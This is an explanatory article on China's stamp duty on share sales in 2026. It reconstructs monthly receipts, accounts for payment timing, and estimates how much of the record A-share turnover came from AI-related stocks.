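# China's stamp duty on share sales and the AI stock boom of 2026

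## What did China report, and what is its tax on share sales?

China charges stamp duty on every sale of shares on its mainland stock exchanges. The seller pays 0.05% of the sale's value, and the buyer pays nothing. On 18 September 2026 the Ministry of Finance reported that the tax had raised 216.0 billion yuan from January to August, 82% more than in the same months of 2025. The increase came during a boom in AI shares, meaning those of companies that make chips, memory, optical parts, servers or software for artificial intelligence.

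凤凰网's *财政部：1—8月证券交易印花税2160亿元，同比增长82%* (2026), on the news portal ifeng, reprints the full text of the release. It gives the growth rate but not the amount for 2025, which comes from the ministry's release a year earlier. Wang (2025), in *China's public budget revenue rises to over $2t*, gave that amount as 118.7 billion yuan. The 216.0 billion yuan collected in January to August 2026 is 1.82 times that, an increase of 82% over the same period of 2025. Receipts in January to August 2025 were themselves 81.7% higher than in the same period of 2024, so a weak 2025 does not explain the jump. The 2024 figure was therefore about 65 billion yuan, and receipts more than tripled in two years.

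In 证券时报's *今年前8个月证券交易印花税同比增长82%*, the reporter Han Yu attributed the latest rise mainly to a higher value of shares traded. Technology companies played a large part in that increase. Three stocks, including the optical-parts makers Eoptolink Technology and TFC Optical Communication, accounted for more than 2% of all trading in the first six months, according to Yicai's *Chinese Equity Market Turnover Doubles in First Half on Tech Stocks* (2026).

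The eight-month total of 216.0 billion yuan is about $32.3 billion, which implies a rate of about 6.7 yuan to the dollar. That is consistent with the rate at the end of August, when Caixin's *China’s State Capital Budget Revenue Jumps 40% as SOE Remittances Rise* (2026) equated 257.5 billion yuan with $38.3 billion, or 6.72 to the dollar. A year earlier the rate was about 7.1, going by Wang's conversion of China's budget revenue. Because the yuan gained value in between, the tax grew by more than 90% in dollars, compared with 82% in yuan, the currency in which sellers pay.

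### The duty on share sales and total stamp tax

The ministry publishes two stamp tax figures on the same line, and they are easy to confuse. Total stamp tax came to 385.8 billion yuan in the eight months, up 35.6%. The duty on share sales, which the ministry calls the securities transaction stamp tax, made up 56% of that total. Mistaking the total for the duty on share sales would overstate the duty by almost four-fifths and understate its growth by more than half.

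The other 169.8 billion yuan came from taxes on documents. The rate table at the end of 全国人民代表大会's *中华人民共和国印花税法* (2021), the Chinese text of the Stamp Tax Law, has a separate rate for each kind:

- 0.005% of the amount of a bank loan
- 0.03% of the price in a contract for goods, construction or freight
- 0.05% of the price of a building or a land-use right
- 0.1% of the rent in a lease
- 0.025% of the capital in a company's account books

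China also taxes the sale of a stake in an unlisted company as a document, at 0.05% of the price. The revenue therefore counts toward total stamp tax but not toward the duty on share sales.

These document taxes hardly grew. Total stamp tax rose 35.6% to 385.8 billion yuan, which implies about 284.5 billion a year earlier. Share sales made up 118.7 billion of that earlier total, so documents brought in about 165.8 billion in 2025, and this rose about 2% to 169.8 billion in 2026. Share sales supplied about 97 billion of the 101 billion yuan increase in total stamp tax.

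In some months, nearly all stamp tax comes from share sales. Total stamp tax for January to July was 353.0 billion yuan, so August added 32.8 billion, of which 29.6 billion came from share sales. Tax on share sales comes in every week, but many businesses pay stamp tax on their documents by the quarter, within 15 days after the quarter ends, so those payments are concentrated in January, April, July and October.

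### How the tax works

The legal basis is the National People's Congress' *Stamp Tax Law of the People's Republic of China* (2021), which took effect on 1 July 2022 and replaced a provisional regulation of 1988. Article 3 puts the tax on the party that transfers the shares and expressly spares the party that receives them. Under Articles 5 and 8 the amount due is the value of the transaction multiplied by the rate:

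duty = sale value × 0.05%

An investor who sells shares for 100,000 yuan pays 50 yuan in stamp duty, whether they bought the shares for 80,000 yuan and made a profit of 20,000 or bought them for 150,000 and lost 50,000. The duty therefore brings in money as long as people keep selling, even in a market where most are losing money and a tax on profits would bring in little.

The tax adds up for investors who sell often, however. Someone who holds 100,000 yuan of shares all year owes nothing, while a trader who sells the same holding and buys it back once a week for 50 weeks owes 2,500 yuan, or 2.5% of the holding, if its value stays the same. The tax also rises with share prices, because it applies to the value of the shares sold and not their number. According to Yicai, Zhongji Innolight, the world's largest maker of high-speed optical transceiver modules (parts that turn electrical signals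 into light and back), more than doubled in value in the first half of 2026, which means the duty on selling one of its shares also more than doubled.

Sellers pay 0.05%, half the 0.1% that the law sets for securities transactions. The Ministry of Finance and the State Taxation Administration halved the tax in a one-sentence notice issued on 27 August 2023, *财政部 税务总局关于减半征收证券交易印花税的公告* (2023), which took effect the next day and aimed to enliven the capital market and raise investors' confidence. The notice has no end date and was still the basis for the tax in 2026. It did not amend the law, so 0.1% remains the statutory rate and 0.05% is a concession.

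Foreign investors pay the same rate. Many of them buy mainland shares through Stock Connect, a trading link between the Hong Kong exchange and those in Shanghai and Shenzhen. Hong Kong's clearing house, HKSCC (2023), told its members in a circular that the cut from 0.1% to 0.05% also applied to sales through the link.

Article 3 limits the duty on share sales to stocks and to depositary receipts based on stocks, which are certificates that stand for shares held elsewhere. It does not cover bonds or fund units, including units in exchange-traded funds, which hold a basket of shares and trade like a single share. An investor who sells units in a fund of chip makers therefore pays no stamp duty, but the fund pays it when it sells any of its chip shares. The law exempts certain documents, such as farmers' sales contracts and contracts for interest-free loans, but none of these exemptions excuses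 any group of people from the duty on share sales.

When shares are transferred without a price, Article 7 sets the taxable value at the closing price on the last trading day before the transfer is registered, or at their face value if there is no closing price.

The securities depository and clearing institution, which records who owns which shares and settles the trades, withholds the duty on the day the transaction is complete, so sellers do not file a return. It then has five days after the end of each week to pay the tax authority the duty and any interest that banks have paid on it. Withholding makes the tax cheap to collect and hard to evade. Duty on sales in the last days of a month can reach the treasury the next month, so a month's receipts do not exactly match that month's trading.

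### A-shares and turnover

Mainland China has three stock exchanges, in Shanghai, Shenzhen and Beijing. Beijing's is by far the smallest. Shares of mainland companies that trade on these exchanges in yuan are called A-shares. Hong Kong's exchange is separate. Hong Kong charges its own stamp duty, which goes to its own government and is not included in the ministry's figures.

Turnover is the value of the shares traded in a period. Each trade is counted once, not separately for buyer and seller, so a sale of 100,000 yuan of shares adds 100,000 yuan to turnover. The mainland markets had a record turnover of 421 trillion yuan in 2025, according to BOFIT (2026), the Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies. To compare periods of different length, analysts use average daily turnover, which is turnover divided by the number of trading days. For A-shares, this was 2.7 trillion yuan in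 January to August 2026, up 72.8% on a year earlier, according to *拆解证券交易印花税高增长的底层逻辑* (2026), a Securities Daily article carried by the financial portal 东方财富网.

The ministry's total closely matches an estimate from these numbers. At 0.05%, a day's turnover of 2.7 trillion yuan yields 1.35 billion yuan of duty. The first eight months of 2026 had about 160 trading days, which gives 216 billion yuan. The closeness of the match is partly luck, since 2.7 trillion is a rounded figure and the government receives the duty after a short delay. Still, the match confirms that the tax falls on only one side of each trade, and it makes it unlikely that the duty has any large source other than A-shares. The same numbers put turnover for the eight months at roughly 430 trillion yuan, already more than in the whole of 2025.

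### Running totals and single months

The ministry's monthly releases contain running totals. The September release covers January to August, and the previous one, reproduced in 金融界's *财政部：1—7月全国证券交易印花税1864亿元 同比增长99.2%* (2026), covers January to July. The amount the tax raised in August alone is the later total minus the earlier one.

| Duty on share sales, billion yuan | 2025 | 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
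| January to July | 93.6 | 186.4 | +99.2% |
| January to August | 118.7 | 216.0 | +82% |
| August alone, by subtraction | 25.1 | 29.6 | +18% |

The 93.6 billion yuan for January to July 2025 is calculated from the growth rate (186.4 ÷ 1.992). The ministry rounds its totals to the nearest 100 million yuan, so a monthly figure calculated from them can be off by about that much, which is too little to matter here. 新浪财经's *证券交易印花税增速放缓，却非年内最低，为何与年内最低成交量背离了？* (2026) gives the same 29.6 billion yuan for August, up 17.93% from a year earlier and down about 6% from July.

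The published growth rate covers the year so far, so strong earlier months kept it high after monthly growth slowed. It fell from 99.2% for the first seven months to 82% for the first eight, but receipts in August alone grew by only 18%. The rate for the first nine months was still 65.1%, as 金融界's *财政部：前三季度证券交易印花税同比增长65.1%* (2026) reported on 23 October, although September's receipts were below those of September 2025.

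## Why did the tax rise 82% when trading rose 72%?

The rise in trading accounts for most of the increase in tax. The rest comes from a change in how much tax the treasury received for each yuan of shares traded. It received slightly more than the 0.05% rate implies in 2026 and clearly less in 2025. The rate was the same in both years, so the most likely cause is when the money arrived.

### From turnover to tax

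A-share turnover was about 427 trillion yuan in January to August 2026, up 71.7% year on year, according to the Chinese financial news service Cailian Press in an article carried by 新浪财经. Average daily turnover rose slightly more, by 72.8%, because the eight months had 160 trading days in 2026 and 161 in 2025.

At the legal rate, this turnover should have produced:

427 trillion × 0.05% = 213.5 billion yuan

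The ministry reported 216.0 billion yuan in duty. Dividing the 427 trillion yuan of turnover by 1.717 gives about 249 trillion for 2025. The expected duty on that was 124.3 billion yuan, but the treasury received 118.7 billion.

| January to August | 2025 | 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turnover, trillion yuan | 249 | 427 | +71.7% |
| Duty expected at 0.05%, billion yuan | 124.3 | 213.5 | +71.7% |
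| Duty received, billion yuan | 118.7 | 216.0 | +82% |
| Duty received per 10,000 yuan traded, yuan | 4.77 | 5.06 | +6% |

Turnover grew by 71.7%, and the duty received per yuan traded grew by 6%. Combined, these give the 82% growth that the ministry reported (1.717 × 1.06 = 1.82). Higher turnover accounts for about 85 billion yuan of the 97 billion yuan increase in duty, and higher receipts per yuan traded account for the other 12 billion.

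Most of the gap between 72% and 82% comes from the low 2025 tax figure. If the treasury had received the full 124.3 billion yuan that year, the tax would have grown by 74%, only two percentage points more than turnover.

This arithmetic shows where the gap is but not what caused it. 新浪财经 gives four reasons for the high receipts of 2026: more turnover, investors switching quickly between popular shares, quantitative trading and margin trading. These may well explain why turnover rose so much, but they cannot explain why the tax rose faster than turnover, because every seller pays the same 0.05%, however often they trade and whether or not they borrow to do it. Higher share prices cannot explain it either, because they raise turnover and tax in equal proportion.

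Rounding in the turnover figure is too small to explain the gap. If the true turnover were half a trillion yuan higher or lower than 427 trillion, the expected duty would change by only 0.25 billion yuan.

The tax covers some trades that A-share turnover leaves out, which could explain part of the 2026 figure. China's stamp tax law also applies to shares traded on other nationwide venues that the State Council, China's cabinet, has approved. But the extra trades would push receipts above 0.05% of A-share turnover, and in 2025 receipts were below that level.

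### Duty that arrives after the period ends

The remaining possible explanation is payment timing. Under the weekly payment rule, duty on a Monday sale can take up to 11 days to reach the treasury. This delay affects the eight-month total only at its two ends, because January's receipts include duty on some December sales and duty on some August sales arrives in September.

The delay probably reduced the 2025 total. August 2025 ended on a Sunday, so the duty on sales from 25 to 29 August was due in the first days of September. August receipts averaged about 1.2 billion yuan per trading day, which puts that week's duty at around 6 billion. It may have been more, because trading was picking up quickly.

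In exchange, the treasury received duty in January 2025 on the last two trading days of 2024, but trading was much thinner then. GMT8 Press' *Securities trading stamp duty reaches 73.3 billion yuan in the first quarter* (2026) gives growth of 78.1% for the first quarter of 2026, which implies 41.2 billion yuan a year earlier. That is about 0.7 billion per trading day, or 1.4 billion for two days. On these estimates, the treasury received 4.6 billion yuan less than the period's trading implied, compared with an actual shortfall of 5.6 billion.

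The delay probably added to the 2026 total. January's receipts included duty on sales from 29 to 31 December 2025. BOFIT's figure of 421 trillion yuan in trading for the whole of 2025 leaves about 172 trillion for September to December, or 2.1 trillion a trading day, so three days' duty came to about 3.2 billion yuan. If the clearing house paid the previous week's duty on Monday 31 August 2026, only the duty on that day's sales, about 1 billion yuan, was left for September. The net gain would be 2.2 billion yuan, close to the actual excess of 2.5 billion.

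With both adjustments, expected receipts are 119.7 billion yuan in 2025 and 215.7 billion in 2026, an increase of 80%. Payment timing could therefore explain nearly the whole gap. But this assumes the clearing house pays on the first working day after each week ends. If it always waited until the last permitted day, the expected increase would be only about 75%, and most of the gap would remain unexplained.

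### Receipts month by month

Because the ministry publishes running totals, only the combined figure for January and February comes directly from a release. The others are subtractions.

| 2026 | Duty on share sales, billion yuan | Origin of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| January and February | 49.9 | Published total |
| March | 23.4 | 73.3 − 49.9 |
| April | 20.2 | 93.5 − 73.3 |
| May | 32.7 | Subtraction by Cailian Press |
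| June | 28.7 | Subtraction by Cailian Press |
| July | 31.5 | Subtraction by Cailian Press |
| August | 29.6 | 216.0 − 186.4 |

The published total for January and February comes from GMT8 Press' *Stamp duty on securities trading in January and February* (2026), the first-quarter total from GMT8 Press, the January to April total from a headline on the business news site 每经网 (2026), and the January to July total from 金融界. Adding the Cailian Press figures for May, June and July to the January to April total gives 186.4 billion yuan, which exactly matches the ministry's total for January to July.

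Receipts were lowest in April, after share prices fell in March. The CSI 300, an index of 300 large mainland companies, fell 5.5% that month, and the STAR 50, which tracks 50 large companies on Shanghai's technology board, fell 15.6% (Shanghai Stock Exchange, 2026).

Receipts were highest in May, even though the Labour Day holiday left only 18 trading days. They averaged 1.8 billion yuan per trading day, which would require average daily turnover of 3.6 trillion yuan. Actual turnover was about 3.2 trillion yuan a day, so some of May's receipts must have come from sales in April.

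### Why August brought in more than June

The mismatch is largest in August. Average daily turnover fell to 2.25 trillion yuan, the lowest of the year to that point, yet the treasury received 29.6 billion yuan, more than the 28.7 billion it received in June, a much busier month. The Cailian Press article on 新浪财经 suggests three possible causes: the timing of payments to the treasury, the settlement of trades across month-ends, and differences in what the tax and turnover statistics cover. It does not estimate the size of each.

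One simple way to test the first two is to assume that duty arrives a month late and compare each month's receipts with the previous month's trading. China's central bank publishes average daily turnover for the Shanghai and Shenzhen exchanges, which leaves out only the small Beijing exchange:

- **April and May:** 朱 (2026), in *央行发布2026年5月金融市场运行数据*, gives 3.18 trillion yuan a day for May, up 35.8% from April, which implies 2.34 trillion in April.
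- **June:** 3.11 trillion, from 金融界's *央行：6月两市日均成交额31144亿元 环比减少2.1%* (2026).
- **July:** 2.69 trillion, from 中金在线's *2026年7月金融市场运行情况* (2026).
- **August:** 2.24 trillion, from 证券时报's *央行：8月沪深两市日均成交额22414.5亿元 环比减少16.5%*.

Multiplying each figure by the month's trading days and by 0.05% gives the duty that its trading should have produced.

| 2026, billion yuan | Duty on the same month's trading | Duty on the previous month's trading | Duty received |
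|---|---|---|---|
| April | 24.6 | not available | 20.2 |
| May | 28.6 | 24.6 | 32.7 |
| June | 32.7 | 28.6 | 28.7 |
| July | 30.9 | 32.7 | 31.5 |
| August | 23.5 | 30.9 | 29.6 |

With a one-month lag, the previous month's trading predicts June's tax receipts almost exactly, and July's and August's to within 1.3 billion yuan. Estimates based on the same month's trading miss by 4.0 billion in June and 6.1 billion in August. The lag doesn't explain May, when the treasury received 32.7 billion yuan, although April's trading should have produced only 24.6 billion.

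April's receipts probably didn't come entirely from March's trading either. A-share trading on the Shanghai Stock Exchange averaged 1.02 trillion yuan a day in March, which implies about 11.3 billion yuan of duty for the month. If all of April's receipts had come from March's trading, only 8.9 billion yuan would be left for Shenzhen. Shenzhen would then have traded about a fifth less than Shanghai, although it is usually the busier exchange.

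A delay of a full month also conflicts with the law, which requires weekly payment, so duty on sales in early July has to reach the treasury in July. The good fit from June to August is therefore probably a coincidence.

The weekly schedule better explains August. Since 31 July was a Friday, the duty on that week's sales was due in August. That Friday afternoon, 金融界's *沪深两市成交额突破2万亿 较上一日此时放量超2200亿* (2026) reported that Shanghai and Shenzhen turnover had exceeded 2 trillion yuan on each of the week's five days and was on course to exceed 2.6 trillion that day. The week's duty was therefore between 5 and 6.5 billion yuan.

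If the clearing house also paid on Monday 31 August for the week just ended, the treasury received five weekly payments in August, covering 25 trading days rather than the month's 21. That would raise expected receipts from 23.5 billion yuan to 28 or 29 billion, close to the actual 29.6 billion.

The days that moved from one month to the next also differed in turnover. Daily turnover fell from about 2.5 trillion yuan in early August to 1.84 trillion by 25 August, according to 肖 (2026), in *A股成交额，下半年新低！三大指数午后一度翻红*. August's receipts therefore included a fairly busy week from July and lost only one quiet day to September.

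The same schedule predicts 25.4 billion yuan for May, more than 7 billion too little, and 37.5 billion for June, almost 9 billion too much. Both estimates come within a billion yuan of actual receipts if the duty on sales from 25 to 29 May, about 8 billion yuan, reached the treasury before the end of May. That would have been faster than in the other months, and nothing in the published figures explains it. July's estimate is also 3 to 4 billion too low. Weekly payments can produce differences as large as August's, but no fixed delay reproduces the receipts for all five months.

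A single month's receipts are a poor guide to how busy the market was that month. August's, for example, were 26% higher than its trading implied. These errors shrink over longer periods, because duty that arrives late for one month adds to the next month's receipts. First-half turnover was 317.5 trillion yuan, according to Caixin's *Brokerage Licenses Drive Profit Divide Among China’s Online Finance Platforms* (2026). That implies 158.8 billion yuan of duty, and the treasury received 154.9 billion, 2.4% less. Over eight months the difference was 1.2%.

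### The base effect

Receipts in August were only 17.9% higher than a year earlier, which pulled growth for the year to date down from 99.2% to 82%. August's 29.6 billion yuan was still more than the monthly average of 26.6 billion for the first seven months of 2026, and more than the total for any month of 2025.

Growth was slow mainly because receipts were already high in August 2025. They had averaged 13.4 billion yuan a month from January to July 2025, then jumped to 25.1 billion in August as the market surged, 226% more than in August 2024. If August 2025 had only matched the January–July average, the 29.6 billion yuan collected in August 2026 would have been an increase of about 120%.

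A strong month in the earlier year also weighs more in the running total. August supplied 21% of the receipts for January to August 2025, although it was only one month of eight. The growth rate for the eight months is the average of the two parts, weighted by their share of 2025 receipts:

0.79 × 99.2% + 0.21 × 17.9% = 82%

Growth was also uneven before August. The published totals imply increases of about 35% in March, 64% in April and 132% for May to July together. 新浪财经 says monthly growth in the second quarter was often 145% or more, which could be true of May and June but not April.

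Growth in August 2026 looked weak because receipts had been high a year earlier. Even so, payment timing made August's receipts look stronger than its trading. The duty on the month's own sales in Shanghai and Shenzhen was about 23.5 billion yuan, less than the treasury had received in August 2025. September's comparison was with an even higher base, since receipts in September 2025 were 26.1 billion yuan, the most of any month that year.

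## How much of the extra trading was in AI shares?

AI shares accounted for between about 43% and 67% of the extra turnover, depending on how many companies count as AI. The lower figure covers four technology industries in the first half of 2026. The higher figure is an estimate based on a much broader list from the investment bank Goldman Sachs. By either measure, trading in other shares also grew fast.

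"AI-driven trading" can also mean quantitative trading, in which computer programs choose the orders. The AI boom is measured by trading in AI companies' shares, whether a person or a program places the order. Quantitative trading is a different category because a program can also trade shares in other companies, such as banks.

### From DeepSeek's R1 to a record half-year

The boom began in January 2025, when the Chinese start-up DeepSeek released R1, a model that works through a problem in steps before it answers. The release set off a strong rebound in Chinese technology shares, according to China Daily's *China's annual A-share trading turnover hits historic high*. Companies in data and cloud services, semiconductors, AI infrastructure and power led the rebound. Over the following year, Chinese AI shares rose 50% on average, and 103 AI companies listed in Hong Kong or on the mainland,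 according to Deep News' *Goldman Sachs' In-Depth Analysis*.

The list of most-traded shares changed more slowly. In the first half of 2025, A-share turnover was 162.1 trillion yuan, and the most-traded stock was the online broker East Money, with 1.02 trillion. The battery maker CATL and the carmaker BYD came next, and the liquor company Kweichow Moutai was sixth. The figures are from Yicai's count by company and industry, which appears in 东方财富网's *A股上半年成交放317万亿天量！科技股霸榜前20 “榜一大哥”一家能顶4个茅台* (2026).

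Turnover then jumped to about 257 trillion yuan in the second half of 2025, based on Yicai's total of 419.5 trillion for the year, which is slightly below BOFIT's 421 trillion. That half-year figure matches turnover for the whole of 2021 and exceeds the 253 trillion of the 2015 bull market, according to Caixin's *China Stock Trading Sets Annual Record Above 400 Trillion Yuan* (2025). Borrowed money drove the 2015 rally across the whole market, whereas technology shares led the 2025 rally. The STAR 50 rose 36% in 2025 and ChiNext, Shenzhen's index of technology and other fast-growing companies, rose 50%, while the CSI 300 rose 18%, according to BOFIT's *Brisk trading activity on Chinese stock exchanges last year* (2026).

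Trading was heavier still in early 2026. The treasury collected 49.9 billion yuan of duty in January and February, which implies turnover of about 3 trillion yuan a day, compared with an average of 1.7 trillion in 2025. Trading slowed in the spring, then passed 3 trillion a day again in May and June. On 7 July it fell below that level for the first time in 16 trading days, as 东方财富网's *TMT成交额创1个月新低！占比仍超45% 板块内部表现分化 目前估值怎么样了？* (2026) reported.

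First-half turnover in 2026 was 317.5 trillion yuan, 155 trillion more than a year earlier. About 95 trillion of that increase, or roughly three-fifths, had come by the second half of 2025, and the other 60 trillion came in 2026.

### The companies that led

Nineteen stocks each had turnover of more than 1 trillion yuan in the first half of 2026, up from one a year earlier. Most belong to the supply chain for AI data centres, which includes optical modules, memory chips, AI chips, printed circuit boards and servers. The table compares some of the most heavily traded with two older favourites and shows the duty that sellers of each owed.

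| First half of 2026 | Business | Turnover, trillion yuan | Duty at 0.05%, billion yuan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhongji Innolight | Optical modules | 2.83 | 1.4 |
| Eoptolink | Optical modules | 2.45 | 1.2 |
| GigaDevice | Memory chips | 1.79 | 0.9 |
| TFC Optical Communication | Optical parts | 1.63 | 0.8 |
| CATL | Batteries | 1.60 | 0.8 |
| Cambricon | AI chips | 1.57 | 0.8 |
| Kweichow Moutai | Liquor | 0.74 | 0.4 |
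| Industrial and Commercial Bank of China | Banking | 0.28 | 0.1 |

China's five largest state banks together had turnover of 985 billion yuan, about a third of Zhongji Innolight's. East Money's turnover fell from 1.02 trillion to 813 billion yuan, which took it from first place to 28th. BYD dropped from third to 59th.

Higher prices explain part of these totals. GigaDevice's turnover was 429% higher than a year earlier, and its share price rose 281% in the half-year. Cambricon's turnover was 193% higher, and its share price rose 76%. 东方财富网 describes a loop in which rising prices attract buyers, whose trading increases turnover and attracts more money.

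Even so, the best-known AI shares made up little of the market's trading. Combined turnover in the shares of the three optical-parts makers in the table rose from 1.23 trillion to 6.91 trillion yuan, but that rise was less than 4% of the market's total increase. The 20 busiest stocks accounted for 8.86% of trading from January to 4 June, according to 证券时报's data service, compared with 30.2% for the top 20 in the United States. China's record for the top 20 was 18.24%, in 2003. If AI shares supplied a large part of the extra trading, most of that part must have come from hundreds of smaller companies.

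New listings added to the supply of AI shares. Three of the most prominent came in the summer:

- **ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT)**, the world's fourth-largest supplier of DRAM, the working memory in computers, rose 466% above its issue price in late July. The figure comes from International Business Times' *China's AI IPOs Fail To Lift A Slumping Stock Market* (2026).
- **Zhongji Innolight**, already listed on the mainland, added a Hong Kong listing on 30 July, and its shares fell 5% on their debut there. Sales there add nothing to the mainland duty.
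- **Unitree**, a robot maker, listed in August. Retail investors ordered 8,000 times the number of shares on offer, according to *China's Stock Market Has Lost $2.4 Trillion* (2026).

All three came too late to affect the first-half record, though mainland trading in CXMT and Unitree counts toward the eight-month total.

### Trading by industry

The firmest evidence is turnover by industry. Chinese analysts often group electronics, communications, computing and media as TMT (technology, media and telecommunications). Yicai counted the group's turnover in both years, so the calculation needs no assumptions.

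| First half | 2025, trillion yuan | 2026, trillion yuan | Change | Part of the increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four technology industries | 54.15 | 121.42 | +124% | 43% |
| All other shares | 107.96 | 196.08 | +82% | 57% |
| Whole market | 162.11 | 317.50 | +96% | 100% |

The technology industries' share of turnover rose from 33.4% to 38.2%. Turnover in electronics alone, which includes most chip makers, reached 70 trillion yuan, or 22% of the market total.

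Trading outside the technology industries grew by 82%, which suggests the boom was not confined to AI. Had the technology industries kept their earlier 33.4% share of trading, their turnover in 2026 would have been about 106 trillion yuan instead of 121 trillion. The shift toward technology therefore accounts for only about 15 trillion of the 155 trillion yuan increase in total turnover, or one-tenth.

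Technology shares changed hands faster than others. Their first-half turnover was 2.9 times their market value at the end of June, compared with 2.2 times for the rest of the market. They made up 31% of market value and 38% of trading.

Technology's share of trading kept rising into the summer. It was usually above 40% from May and peaked at 52.4% on 10 July, according to 东方财富网's *连续3日占比低于40%！TMT交投活跃度下降 融资余额自7月高峰减超两成* (2026). Liu Chenming, a strategist at the broker GF Securities, puts earlier peaks at about 17% in the smartphone boom of 2009 and 2010, 30% in the mobile internet boom of 2013 to 2015, 40% in the 5G years and the early AI rally, and 45% after DeepSeek. Liu thinks the sector's share of trading naturally rises with its share of market value.

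The four industries are a rough measure of AI shares. They include film studios and makers of ordinary phone parts, but leave out makers of power equipment for AI data centres. They also leave out companies such as Huagong Technology, which is an important supplier to those centres but is listed under machinery in Yicai's count.

### Goldman Sachs's 57%

Goldman's list covers those companies and many more. In an October 2026 report, the bank's China strategist Kinger Lau and colleagues estimated that AI shares made up 42% of the market value of Chinese shares and 57% of trading. *高盛：AI已改写中国股市格局，相关上市公司创造市值近5万亿美元* (冯, 2026) says the bank's definition covers more than 3,000 companies in five layers: power, semiconductors, infrastructure, AI models and applications. About 1,700 of them are worth more than $100 million.

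Both percentages cover Hong Kong as well as the mainland, so they do not describe only the market where the mainland duty applies. They also describe the market in October, after AI shares had begun to fall.

The definition is very wide, because Goldman built its list from companies with any traceable AI revenue. Earlier in 2026 it judged that only about half of their combined value was directly related to AI, according to Deep News. AI accounted for 84% of revenue in software and 60% in electronics manufacturing, but less than 5% in mining and medical services. The bank's 50 favourite AI shares, listed in 金融界's *高盛更新“中国精选AI组合”名单* (2026), include BYD, CATL and the drug research company WuXi AppTec alongside chip makers. Sales of BYD shares prompted by a price war in electric cars may therefore be counted as AI trading.

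Even taken at face value, 57% is a share of all trading and not of the increase. To get from one to the other, it is necessary to know the share a year earlier. Suppose total turnover rises from 100 to 171.7, as it did in January to August, and AI shares are 57% of the new total. AI trading is then 97.9, and the result depends on where it started:

| AI share of trading a year earlier | AI trading before | AI trading after | AI part of the 71.7 increase |
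|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 40 | 97.9 | 57.9, or 81% |
| 50% | 50 | 97.9 | 47.9, or 67% |

Goldman published an earlier figure for AI shares' percentage of market value, but not for their percentage of trading. 赵's *AI重塑中国股市格局！高盛详解中国AI投资双主线* reports that their percentage of market value rose from about 20% in 2024 to 42%. If their percentage of trading had grown in the same proportion, it would have started at about 27%, and AI shares would have accounted for 99% of the increase in trading.

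The industry totals make that very unlikely. Trading outside the four technology industries rose by 88 trillion yuan in the first half. Power equipment and machinery, the industries most likely to include other AI companies, had total turnover of 58 trillion yuan. Even if all of that had been new and tied to AI, at least 30 trillion yuan of the increase would still have come from other industries, such as metals, cars and medicines.

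A better estimate uses the technology industries as a guide. Their share of trading was 38.2% in the first half of 2026 and about 39% in early October, so the date of Goldman's figure probably matters little. If Goldman's broader group moved in line with them, its share a year earlier was:

57% × 33.4 ÷ 38.2 = about 50%

That matches the lower row of the table and puts AI shares' contribution to the increase at 67%. If only the technology industries' share of trading rose, and that of Goldman's other AI companies stayed the same, the earlier figure would be 52% and the contribution 64%. Both estimates assume that the mainland market resembled the combined market, but nobody has published figures to confirm this.

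Higher turnover added 85 billion yuan to stamp duty revenue from January to August. About 37 billion of that came from technology shares on the industry count, or about 57 billion from AI shares on Goldman's definition.

### Other reasons for the rise

These proportions show what people traded but don't explain why they traded more. If low interest on bank deposits led an investor to move savings into the stock market and buy shares in a memory-chip maker, that purchase counts as AI trading. Without an AI boom, some of the money that low rates brought in would have gone into other shares.

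Several causes were already present before AI became the main theme. UBS, the Swiss bank, says the shift toward technology and smaller companies began with a change in government policy in September 2024, four months before R1. BOFIT lists low interest rates, which led some households to put savings into shares, and official pressure since 2023 on state insurers and pension funds to invest more at home. It also cites purchases by the "National Team", the state-owned bodies that buy shares at the government's urging when prices fall. The South China Morning Post attributed the 2025 rally to AI, Beijing's determination to end deflation and savings moving from banks into shares.

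Savings are the strongest of these rival explanations because they can explain why trading rose in nearly every industry. In January, Goldman forecast that 3.6 trillion yuan of new domestic money would enter Chinese shares in 2026, according to Caixin's *Goldman Sees More Than $500 Billion Flow Into Chinese Stocks in 2026* (2026). That sum is small compared with turnover. If half of it had arrived by June, each new yuan would have had to change hands about 86 times in six months to produce the extra 155 trillion yuan of trading. New money can lift prices and encourage people to trade, but most of the increase must have come from existing investors trading more often or at higher prices.

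Insurers and pension funds fit the pattern less well. They tend to hold shares for a long time, so they add little to turnover after the first purchase. UBS links insurers and the National Team to 2022–2024, when defensive shares did best. It links margin trading, exchange-traded funds and private funds to the period since September 2024. BOFIT, however, attributes some of the increase in trading in 2025 to institutions.

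Direct government purchases were too small to affect turnover much. International Business Times reported that the National Team bought about $9 billion (roughly 60 billion yuan) of shares in July 2026. Turnover that month averaged 2.7 trillion yuan a day, so the purchases equalled about 2% of a single day's trading. Their effect on confidence may have been larger, since investors take more risk when they expect the state to step in, but turnover figures cannot show that effect separately.

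Profits also improved, and they are stronger evidence that AI played a part. Earnings of companies outside finance grew 11.8% in the first quarter of 2026, after 0.8% in 2025, according to UBS. Earnings more than tripled on Shanghai's technology board but rose only 5.5% on the main boards. This difference gave investors a reason to prefer technology shares, which low interest rates alone do not.

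Low rates and pressure on insurers were already in place in early 2025, when the busiest stocks included a broker, a carmaker and a liquor company. These factors can account for a general rise in trading, much of which came in the second half of that year, but they explain less of what happened in the spring of 2026. The broker Industrial Securities found that between April and June, trading in AI shares climbed steadily while trading in other shares stayed flat, as money moved from other shares into AI. Within AI, trading rose in chips, circuit boards, optical parts, power and cooling, but stayed low in companies that apply AI, such as those in robotics and education.

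The broker also says that trading in the whole market kept shrinking over those months, but the central bank's figures show that average daily turnover rose 36% from April to May and barely fell in June. The broker's split between AI and other shares is more credible, because the technology industries accounted for a growing proportion of turnover over the same period.

The most likely explanation is that low interest rates and official support raised trading across the market in 2025, and that AI shares then made up a growing part of it and pushed the total higher in 2026. These data cannot show how much trading there would have been without AI.

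### Record trading in a market that lagged

Mainland turnover was setting records, but foreign investors were reading that China had missed the AI boom. *China misses out on AI boom* (The Business Times, 2026) reported that the MSCI China index, which many international funds follow, fell 15% in the first half of 2026, the second-worst performance in the world after Indonesia's. Zhang (2026) reported in *Hong Kong shares drop 11% in first half on Fed pivot* that Hong Kong shares fell 11%, partly because of a lack of AI companies. By late June, Taiwan's benchmark had risen 54% and South Korea's had roughly doubled.

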